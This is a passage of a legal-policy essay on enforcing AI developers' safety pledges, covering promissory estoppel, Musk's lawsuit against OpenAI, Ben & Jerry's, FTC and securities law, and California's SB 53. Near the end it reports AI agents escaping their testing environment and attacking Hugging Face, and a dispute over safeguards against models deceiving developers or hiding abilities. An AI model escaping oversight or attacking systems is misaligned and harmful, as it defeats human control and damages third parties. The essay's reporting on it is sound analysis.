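Scholars disagree about how useful promissory estoppel is in practice. Pham (1994), in *The Waning of Promissory Estoppel*, questioned the common assumption that courts apply it widely. Sidney De Long (1997) and Hillman (1998), in *Questioning the "New Consensus" on Promissory Estoppel*, later called it unimportant because plaintiffs rarely won. Kostritsky (2002), in *The Rise and Fall of Promissory Estoppel*, replied with a survey of five years of cases, which found that plaintiffs won a significant share once she allowed for how weak many of the claims were.

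Part of this dispute is about which claims to count. Lawyers can add promissory estoppel to a contract suit at little expense, in case the contract claim fails. Suppose 100 plaintiffs do so, 70 of them have no clear promise to point to, and 10 of the other 30 win. Then 10% of all the claims succeed, but 33% of the plausible ones do. Reported decisions also leave out claims that the parties settled, which may have been among the strongest. A low overall success rate is therefore weak evidence about the chances of a plaintiff with a clear promise and obvious losses.

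In *The Many Faces of Promissory Estoppel*, Jimenez (2010) examined how courts reasoned and what they awarded in more than 300 cases decided between 1981 and 2008. Most judges required both a promise and reliance, but surprisingly few made the plaintiff show that justice required enforcement, the question the court had focused on in Cohen's case. Successful plaintiffs generally received expectation damages, usually the more generous measure. Jimenez concluded that the doctrine was more important than people had thought.

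The type of case is more informative for safety pledges than any overall rate. Feinberg and Cohen each received a specific promise in person, and each lost a job. The steelworkers and the township relied on general statements made to a large audience, and a safety policy on a website has an even larger audience.

### Four people who might sue over the sample pledge

Suppose a developer has published the sample pledge and then releases a model above T without an assessor's confirmation.

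An employee who took the job because of the pledge has the best claim. Courts have enforced promises to individual employees, as when the Tennessee Court of Appeals upheld a promissory estoppel verdict against Ford for a man who had missed a special retirement plan because he could not transfer back to the company. An AI researcher who turned down a job paying $100,000 a year more, and who kept the emails in which a recruiter quoted the pledge, could show exactly what she had given up. If she would have taken the job anyway, her claim fails for the same reason as Feinberg's extra eighteen months. The developer would also reply that it had paid her everything it promised. After two years she might recover $200,000 in reliance damages, but expectation damages would be hard to calculate, since nobody can say what holding back a model is worth to her personally. If the developer had amended the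 pledge before the release and she had stayed, the developer would also cite *Asmus*.

A donor to a nonprofit developer can easily prove a payment, but it is harder to prove that the developer's pledge prompted it, especially if the donor also admired the founders or hoped for scientific progress. Section 90's special rule for charities makes a donor's promise to a charity binding without proof of reliance, but it gives the donor no similar right when the charity breaks its promise. Elon Musk's claims over his gifts to OpenAI rest on particular conversations and documents that few donors would have.

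Customers have a weaker claim because most will have received what they paid for, and some will be glad to have the new model early. Few will have read the policy, as with the airline passengers whose claim failed in 2004. A bank that chose this developer over a cheaper one because of the pledge could at least cite the difference in price as a loss. But its purchase contract will probably include a clause stating that the contract is the whole agreement, which makes it hard to argue that the bank reasonably relied on a web page. Laws against deceptive advertising may serve customers better.

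A member of the public usually can't show a court that he relied on the pledge. Section 90 covers reliance by a "third person", but that person must have acted, or refrained from acting, because of the promise. Feeling reassured isn't an action, and someone injured by the model was harmed whether or not he had heard of the pledge. A legislator who dropped a bill because of the pledge would come closest to meeting the requirement. But Ypsilanti Township had given up tax revenue and still lost, and a court would be even more reluctant to find that a legislature had given up a law in exchange for a company's assurance.

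A developer that wanted to be held to its word could make each claim stronger.

| Plaintiff | Wording to add | What it would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | In the job offer: "We intend you to rely on this pledge. If we break or weaken it, you may leave with a year's pay." | Proof that the developer expected reliance, and a sum for the court to award |
| Donor | In the gift agreement: "If we break this pledge, we will return your gift." | A link between the pledge and the gift |
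| Customer | In the sales contract: "Every model we supply complies with this pledge. If one does not, you may cancel and recover your fees." | A reason to rely on the pledge despite the rest of the contract |
| Public | In a permit: "The city grants this permit because the developer has made this pledge." | One public body that has clearly acted because of the pledge |

All four plaintiffs would also benefit if the pledge named the test that defines T, ran until a stated date, required six months' notice of any change, and exempted models already in training from later amendments. With these additions, most of them would hardly need promissory estoppel, because they would have something close to an ordinary contract. A developer that wanted to avoid liability could instead state prominently that its policy gives nobody any legal rights.

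### The four tests

Promissory estoppel helps the sample pledge only slightly on the first test. The developer can still change the pledge, but someone who has already acted on the old version may have a claim. If an employee can show that the pledge was part of her contract, the developer must also give reasonable notice of the change.

On the second test, promissory estoppel is of little help in discovering a breach. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, but the plaintiff first needs enough evidence of a breach to keep a judge from dismissing the case.

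Promissory estoppel helps most with the third test, because it may give a few outsiders and employees a right to sue over a pledge that isn't a contract. Employees have the strongest claims, but they may not want to sue the company they work for. The people a dangerous model would put at risk have the weakest claims.

Courts compensate plaintiffs for their own losses, not for the danger to everyone else. If fifty employees each proved that they had lost $300,000, the developer would owe $15 million, which a model bringing in $1 billion a month would earn in about eleven hours. An order to withhold the model would cost the developer far more. The judge in Ypsilanti issued a similar order, but it lasted only until the appeal. A plaintiff seeking such an order would also have to learn of the planned release in time to stop it.

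## When founders go to law over a company's mission

Elon Musk was better placed to sue over a broken promise than almost anyone else who relies on an AI developer's word. He had helped found OpenAI, given it tens of millions of dollars and kept the emails, and he could afford to litigate for years. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

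### What the founders wrote to each other

In June 2015, Sam Altman emailed Musk a plan for an AI lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement" and a foundation would own the technology. Musk replied, "Agree on all." In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) presented this exchange as evidence of a binding agreement. He also relied on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, which it filed in Delaware in December 2015. The certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to charitable purposes and ruled out private gain. Its wording on openness was weaker, since OpenAI would only "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

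Musk never had a signed agreement that put conditions on his gifts. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge Gonzalez Rogers (2026) put those gifts at about $38 million, of which $12.7 million paid for office space. Musk had claimed more than $44 million.

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing they needed. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, while the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. That September Musk told them to go off on their own or commit to the nonprofit, and said he would give nothing more until they committed. Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, another founder, sent similar assurances. But in November he wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added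 that if they became a b-corp (a for-profit company with a social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie".

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying its rent until September 2020. Altman sent him draft terms for the new capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. When the press covered the new company, Musk asked Altman only to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

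These documents show how easily founders can mistake shared enthusiasm for a commitment. Altman reassured Musk by email, but didn't state how long OpenAI would remain a nonprofit or what would happen if it changed. Brockman's notes are much more damaging, but they bear on whether he was honest with Musk in 2017, not on whether OpenAI had agreed to stay a nonprofit forever.

### Twenty-six claims become two

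Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He alleged a "Founding Agreement" under which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for humanity's benefit and would publish its technology unless safety required otherwise. He claimed breach of contract and promissory estoppel, among other things, and wanted the court to make OpenAI perform the agreement or at least return his money. Fortune (2024) reported in March that OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent". Musk withdrew it in June before any judge had ruled on the estoppel claim, then sued again in federal court in August, where he had 26 claims by November.

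He had still not produced a signed Founding Agreement. That October, a legal scholar told Fortune (2024) that a signed agreement would have greatly strengthened his case. The main claims had different outcomes.

| Claim | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | Dismissed, May 2025 | Both sides agreed that no single document was a contract, and the emails did not add up to one |
| Implied contract | Survived, but Musk gave it up in October 2025 | The judge made him choose between this claim and unjust enrichment |
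| False advertising | Dismissed, May 2025 | Musk had helped to write the public statement that he said had misled him |
| Claims on OpenAI's own behalf | Dismissed, May 2025 | Musk lacked standing to bring them |
| Racketeering | Dismissed, August 2025 | He had not shown that the defendants ran OpenAI as a fraudulent enterprise |
| Fraud | Survived, but Musk dropped it in April 2026 | He asked to streamline the case just before trial |
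| Charitable trust and unjust enrichment | Went to trial | The facts were in dispute |

Gonzalez Rogers (2025) gave her reasons for the May 2025 dismissals in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She noted that, by Musk's own account, he had agreed to fund OpenAI in June 2015, six months before the announcement appeared. In the August ruling on racketeering, the judge found that Musk had added too little detail to his earlier allegations (MLex, 2025).

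### Can a donor enforce a charity's purpose?

The surviving trust claim depended on a question that would affect many other donors. A charitable trust is property that its holder must use for a stated charitable purpose. To create one in California, a donor must show that they intend to, hand over some property and have a charitable purpose. Until 1964 only the state's attorney general could enforce such a trust. That year, the California Supreme Court extended the right to trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest", partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor who had funded a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA sue the university for failing to appoint someone qualified to it.

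OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to end Musk's claim without a trial, arguing that he had no standing and that there was no trust to enforce. Musk had made much of his donations through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but may still advise the fund on where to send it. OpenAI argued that by giving up ownership, Musk had also given up any legal interest in the money.

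Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. The current Restatement of Trusts, which California courts often consult, lists donors who create a charitable trust among those who may enforce it, whereas the 1959 version excluded them. Musk had also advised the funds to pay OpenAI, and they had done so. She thought denying standing to everyone who gives through an intermediary would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

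Whether Musk had created a trust was less clear. A gift can create one if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for an organisation's general purposes. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. In March 2025, the judge called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" and refused his request to block OpenAI's planned restructuring until the trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she thought the balance of fairness would favour Musk if a trust existed, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, seven months before the verdict.

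The ruling on standing gives donors more power than Tallarita's account of nonprofit law suggests. But it is one trial judge's reading of California law. Other judges need not follow it, and OpenAI could challenge it again while defending its victory on appeal.

Neither of Musk's two conditions was about safety. If he had won everything, OpenAI might have had to return to nonprofit control and publish more of its technology, but neither condition would have required it to test a model or hold one back. Publishing a dangerous model would make it harder to contain. The founders had called safety "a first-class requirement" in an email, but did not make it a duty that a court could enforce.

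### What each side told the jury

Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Only two claims were left, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. Musk wanted up to $134 billion to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, OpenAI to return to nonprofit status, and Altman and Brockman to be removed (Fortune (2026)).

Musk told jurors the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". His lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo said the founders had emptied the nonprofit by moving its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit company, and had then abandoned their commitments to openness and safety after Microsoft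 agreed to invest $10 billion in 2023.

Altman and OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Their lawyers told the court his donations had come without conditions. They said he had supported a for-profit arm himself and had fallen out with the others because they wouldn't let him control it. He had since founded a competitor, xAI, and they called the lawsuit an attempt to damage a rival (Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

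The jury only advised the judge. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, its nine members unanimously found that both claims were filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case, including a claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether there was a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly.

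Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the limitations period began was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeal courts rarely reopen such findings, and even a successful appeal might only lead to another trial. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, expected the appeal to depend on a narrow point, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed.

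### Too early to prove, then too late to sue

A limitation period is a deadline for bringing a claim. It protects defendants from answering for events that witnesses no longer remember, and lets them plan without worrying about old disputes. Musk had three years to bring the trust claim. Gonzalez Rogers had applied a two-year limit to unjust enrichment in her January ruling. In California the period may start only when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. Musk filed his federal case on 5 August 2024, so the trust claim was late if he had reason to know of the breach before 5 August 2021.

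| Date | Event | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that his co-founders are "swindling" him | 2020 |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company | March 2022 |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion | July 2022 |
| September 2020 | Musk writes that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI | September 2023 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion | January 2026 |

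Only the last event left Musk enough time. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he couldn't have seen how far it had gone until 2023. Some of the documents supported him. In March 2019 Altman told him that investors in the new company understood that "they should never expect a profit". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him about the cap on profits, which was above $250 billion, or about the transfer of almost all the nonprofit's intellectual property. But Musk had publicly complained about Microsoft more than ten months before the cut-off, which made it hard for him to argue that he had no reason to suspect anything.

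If Musk had sued in 2019, a judge might well have found no breach. The nonprofit still controlled the new company, investors' returns were capped, and OpenAI had publicly put its mission ahead of profit.

Suppose a company moves a tenth of the way from its original mission each year. A reasonable founder should notice once it has gone 20% of the way, but a court would be convinced of a breach only at 60%. The founder has reason to investigate from year two, so a three-year clock runs out in year five. Convincing proof arrives in year six. More generally, if suspicion comes at time *s*, proof at time *b* and the limit is *m* years, the founder can bring a strong case in time only when

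b − s < m.

The law is less harsh than this suggests, because the time limit for suing shouldn't start to run before a breach has occurred. But a defendant can argue in year two that a step is too small to count as a breach, and in year six that the same step started the time limit. Courts allow alternative arguments, so OpenAI could maintain both that it had broken no promise and that Musk should have noticed the alleged breach years ago. A company can benefit from this even if it didn't plan its changes with this in mind.

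Founders can reduce the problem when they draft the original agreement. They could list the events that would count as a breach, such as moving more than a tenth of the nonprofit's assets to another company. They could also require the company to certify each year that it has kept its promises, so that a false certificate would give them a fresh claim. A founder who later begins to have doubts can propose a tolling agreement, in which both sides agree to suspend the deadline for suing while they talk. If Musk had proposed one in 2019 and OpenAI had refused, he would at least have known that he couldn't safely wait to sue.

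### A rival as the enforcer

OpenAI's lawyers had evidence for their account of Musk's motives. Musk had offered $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI responded with counterclaims of unfair competition, which the judge allowed to proceed (Swift, 2025, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*). Two days before the trial, he reportedly suggested a settlement to OpenAI's founders. When Brockman rebuffed him, Musk threatened to make Brockman and Altman "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week (The Ringer, 2026).

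A bad motive doesn't make a claim false, and a lawsuit of this kind may need a plaintiff with a private reason to bring it. The damages Musk wanted would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm, so a donor who had given $1,000 would have had to spend millions on lawyers to win money for someone else. A rival has a reason to spend that much because it gains when its competitor has to restructure or loses its chief executive. Musk's lawsuit also made Brockman's notes and Microsoft's internal emails public.

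But a rival's interests overlap with the public's only by accident. It may delay suing until that would do the most damage, as OpenAI accused Musk of doing, or settle for something that benefits only itself. Murray and Andhov concluded that the case showed how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance rules.

### Ben & Jerry's had a contract

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield's ice cream company, Ben & Jerry's, was sold to the consumer goods group Unilever for $326 million in 2000 under a written merger agreement. The agreement set up an independent board with primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. Most of the directors were independent and chose their own successors, so the board could defend the agreement long after the founders had given up control.

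In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the territories occupied by Israel. Unilever circumvented the decision on 29 June 2022 by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, which would continue sales as before. Ben & Jerry's board voted five to two to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, and the company filed its case on 5 July. Limitation periods were not a problem because the alleged breach was a single transaction that Unilever had announced six days earlier.

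The contract didn't stop the sale. A federal judge in New York refused to block it that August because Ben & Jerry's had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge thought the risk that customers would confuse the two businesses was speculative, since the licensee would use the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The parties settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to respect the board's responsibility for the social mission and to pay for donations to human rights groups, but the licensee kept the business.

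Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024. It alleged that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking its public statements about Gaza, and later that Unilever had removed its chief executive without properly consulting the board. Unilever rejected the accusations. Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying that the company had lost its independence. In December, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced new rules for Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which cost the chair and two other directors their seats. Magnum described the changes as good governance, but Cohen called them a power grab. The second lawsuit was still undecided at the end of 2025.

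The merger agreement gave the board a clear right to sue and enough bargaining power to win a settlement. Its weakness was how it divided powers between the board and Unilever. Selling a foreign business is an operational decision, but this sale reversed a decision the board had made about the mission. Unilever also owned the assets and paid the staff, so it could act first and leave the board to object afterwards. In Hart's terms, Unilever kept most of the residual control rights.

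### DeepMind had a promise from its buyer

When DeepMind's founders sold their London AI laboratory to Google in January 2014, they asked for safeguards, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. The parties never published the full terms. Musk attended the board's first meeting, held in 2015 at the headquarters of his rocket company SpaceX. In his 2024 complaint, he called the board "a façade" meant to slow down regulation. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself to keep it away from Google, so he wasn't a neutral observer.

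The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would have given DeepMind more control over its most powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021 without an agreement, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. The founders never sued Google. Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its researchers and computing power, so their strongest threat was to leave.

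| Company | What the founders had in writing | Who could sue | Realistic remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Emails and a certificate of incorporation | The attorney general and, on one judge's reading, a donor | Money for the nonprofit, or an order blocking the restructuring before it was complete |
| Ben & Jerry's | A merger agreement and later a settlement | The company, through its independent board | A settlement, or an order to respect a specific term |
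| DeepMind | Sale terms that remain unpublished | Perhaps the founders, if the terms were binding | More negotiation, or resignation |

Ben & Jerry's had the best legal position of the three, and it was able to sue within a week. Its experience suggests that a good contract gives founders a way to fight a powerful owner, but doesn't stop the owner from acting while they fight. Founders have the most bargaining power before they sell or donate, when they can still refuse.

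### The four tests

Suppose a founder donated $40 million to a nonprofit developer under a signed agreement that the developer would keep the sample pledge. The developer could not change the pledge alone, at least for that gift, so the agreement does much better on the first test than a blog post. If the founder had only emails expressing support for the pledge, the developer could argue, as OpenAI did, that the money came without conditions.

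Founders who leave a company soon lose track of what it is doing. Musk learned about Brockman's notes only through the lawsuit, more than six years after Brockman wrote them. An independent board inside the company is more likely to notice a breach, if the owner can't remove its members. The sample pledge also makes a breach easier to date than a broad mission does. Each release of a model above T without an assessor's confirmation is a separate event, so the founder would know when the time limit for suing had started to run, as long as the release was public.

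On the third test, a founder with a signed agreement may have the right and the money to sue. But that right may be of little use after the founder retires, loses interest or starts a competing company. Ben & Jerry's dealt with this by giving the job of enforcement to a board that chose its own members, but the new owner then changed the rules for membership.

A breach could in theory be expensive, since Musk's expert put OpenAI's gains from his donations at $134 billion. But the federal case took 21 months to reach a verdict, and OpenAI paid Musk nothing. A founder who wanted to stop a release would need an order within days. The New York judge's refusal to block the ice cream sale suggests that such an order might be hard to get. Catastrophic harm is irreparable, but the developer would call it speculative, and the founder might have no assessor's report to prove otherwise.

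## Laws that hold a company to what it has published

Musk had to show that OpenAI owed something to him personally. A public official doesn't have to show this when enforcing a law that forbids companies from misleading people or requires them to follow their published policies. Both kinds of law now apply to AI developers.

### Deception and changed privacy policies

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't need to find a customer who read the claim, so it avoids one of the problems that defeated Northwest's passengers. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

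The leading example of a changed promise is Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. Its website said that it did not sell, rent or lend customers' personal information. According to the FTC's (2004) complaint, the company also promised to notify customers of any material change and let them opt out. In April 2003 it rented out customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, along with their children's age ranges and sex. In June it rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it already held.

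The FTC charged that the original claims were false, that applying the new policy to old information was unfair, and that failing to announce the change as promised was deceptive. "You can change the rules, but not after the game has been played," an FTC official said in ClickZ's *"Hooked on Phonics" Firm Settles FTC Privacy Charges*. Gateway settled without admitting guilt, so no court ruled on the charges. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals, and the FTC's order barred it from applying material policy changes to information already collected unless customers opted in.

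If a developer kept the sample pledge on its website but secretly released a model without an assessor's confirmation, the first charge would fit quite well. The FTC would still have to show that the pledge mattered to customers, which might be true of a bank but perhaps not of someone who uses a chatbot for recipes.

The Gateway case is harder to apply to a pledge that the developer openly changes. Families had given the company information under its old policy and couldn't take it back. The AI customer in the most similar position is a business that relied on the pledge when it signed a three-year contract or rebuilt its software around the developer's models. A monthly subscriber can avoid most of the injury by canceling. Members of the public whom a dangerous model might harm gave the developer nothing under the old policy. The company also remained free to rent out information that it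 collected under its new policy, which suggests that a developer could release future models under a new safety policy. FTC staff cited the case in 2024 when they warned AI companies against quietly changing their terms, but the warning was about customers' data.

The third charge is more useful for safety promises. A developer that promises six months' notice of any change, and then makes one without notice, has deceived its customers whatever the change was. But section 5 does not require a company to promise notice.

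### What shareholders can sue over

Investors can sue a company over a false statement of material fact that cost them money. American courts usually reject claims based on vague assurances, which they call puffery. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued because chief executive Mark Hurd had promoted the company's ethics code and then resigned after breaking it. The Ninth Circuit held that such a code is "inherently aspirational" because it describes how a company wants people to behave without asserting that everyone does. If courts treated the code as a factual claim, almost any misconduct by an executive could become securities fraud.

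*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) concerned statements that sounded a little more factual. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare's rules and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. In 2016, regulators found serious failures and stopped Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers. The Second Circuit decided that the statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

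The same court had let a case against JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, go ahead in 2014. The company's prospectus described its pollution control equipment and monitoring teams on duty 24 hours a day. Investors alleged that the equipment was already failing when they bought their shares. These details could mislead investors if the company left out the failures, even though JinkoSolar had not promised never to pollute.

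A developer could word the sample pledge in ways that these courts would treat very differently.

| Statement to investors | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "We are committed to deploying models safely." | Puffery |
| "We will not deploy a model above T until an outside assessor confirms that safeguards S work." | A statement of intention, false only if the company didn't mean it at the time |
| "An outside assessor has confirmed the safeguards on every model we have released above T." | A statement of fact, which investors can sue over if it is false and they lose money |

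Even with the third statement, securities law protects the public only indirectly. Investors can claim for their losses if the share price falls when the truth comes out. But if the company skipped the assessor, released early and took its rival's customers, the price might rise, and its shareholders would have no loss to claim for. Securities law also does little to enforce a promise that the company made sincerely and later withdrew.

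When a company first sells shares to the public, people who buy in the offering can sue it over a material false statement in the registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The rule that protects many forecasts by listed companies doesn't cover initial public offerings.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows the cautious style this encourages. Anthropic calls its legal structure "consistent with our commitment" to safety. It says it created its Long-Term Benefit Trust "to help ensure" responsible management, and that the trust "is intended to operate" independently. The cover's firmest statement on safety is that the company must balance investors' interests against its public purpose, which the law already requires. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic's policy included the words "We commit to pause".

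But the offering also led Anthropic to tell prospective shareholders, in a later filing dated 10 November, that it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It might otherwise have kept this private for longer. Securities law gives developers a reason to be more candid about what has happened and more cautious in saying what they will do.

### California's SB 53, step by step

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the first American law that makes AI developers follow their own safety policies. It took effect in January 2026. Brookings describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable public accountability. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a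 model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The steps below follow the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

1. **Publish a framework.** The developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models and uses outside assessors, among other matters. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require the developer to hire an assessor.
2. **Follow it.** The developer must "implement" and "comply with" the framework, so a breach of its own policy becomes a breach of state law.
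3. **Report on each new model.** By the day of release, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to fulfil the framework.
4. **Justify changes.** It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
5. **Tell the truth.** It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.
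6. **Pay for violations.** Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons such as biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

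If a developer put the sample pledge in its framework, releasing a model above T without the assessor's confirmation would be a violation. The developer would then have to disclose on the day of release that no assessor had taken part, or lie and risk a second penalty. This would make a breach much easier to detect than if the pledge were only in the blog post.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A source like those who spoke anonymously to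 Kahn about OpenAI's missing computing power would now have a safer way to report that a company had broken its framework, but only if the person's job included assessing or managing critical safety risks. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The state has few ways to check the reports itself. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that enforcement therefore depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the general approach because the companies have much of the expertise and regulators still lack evidence about which rules work. It also calls for California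 to build its capacity for evaluation.

### The first accusations

The first public accusation came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an allegation by the watchdog group Midas Project that the framework required special safeguards for such a model against behaviour such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

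OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on tests and the judgment of its internal experts, it had found that this model lacked it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy, only stand-ins. It had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

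Nobody has proved the alleged breach in court. The dispute shows how difficult it is to enforce an incomplete promise by statute when the company that wrote the promise also interprets it. OpenAI's interpretation may have been honest, but OpenAI published it when it already had a model to release. If the attorney general had to prove that the interpretation was unreasonable as well as wrong, the developer with the vaguest framework would be the hardest to penalise.

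SB 53 was less useful after a much more serious incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident fell below the act's reporting threshold. Under the act, a loss of control is reportable as such only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, blamed the decision to pass a narrower bill than his earlier one, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

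Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation anyway and sued OpenAI in November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

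*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (CyberScoop, 2026) included no response from OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In August, the company had asked California to extend SB 53 to cover monitoring during training and testing (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*).

The lawsuit is closer to the FTC's method than to SB 53's. Bonta can rely on blog posts and public statements that were never part of a framework, and he has asked for an injunction as well as money. If he wins, older laws against deception may do more to enforce AI safety promises than SB 53, which was written for that purpose. But he sued after the attack, and his case against the same lax practices would have been weaker without it.

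### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers must publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed the original bill's ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have applied regardless of developers' own policies. Illinois has since enacted a third such law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

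The European Union gives developers less freedom to set their own terms. Its AI Act requires them to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

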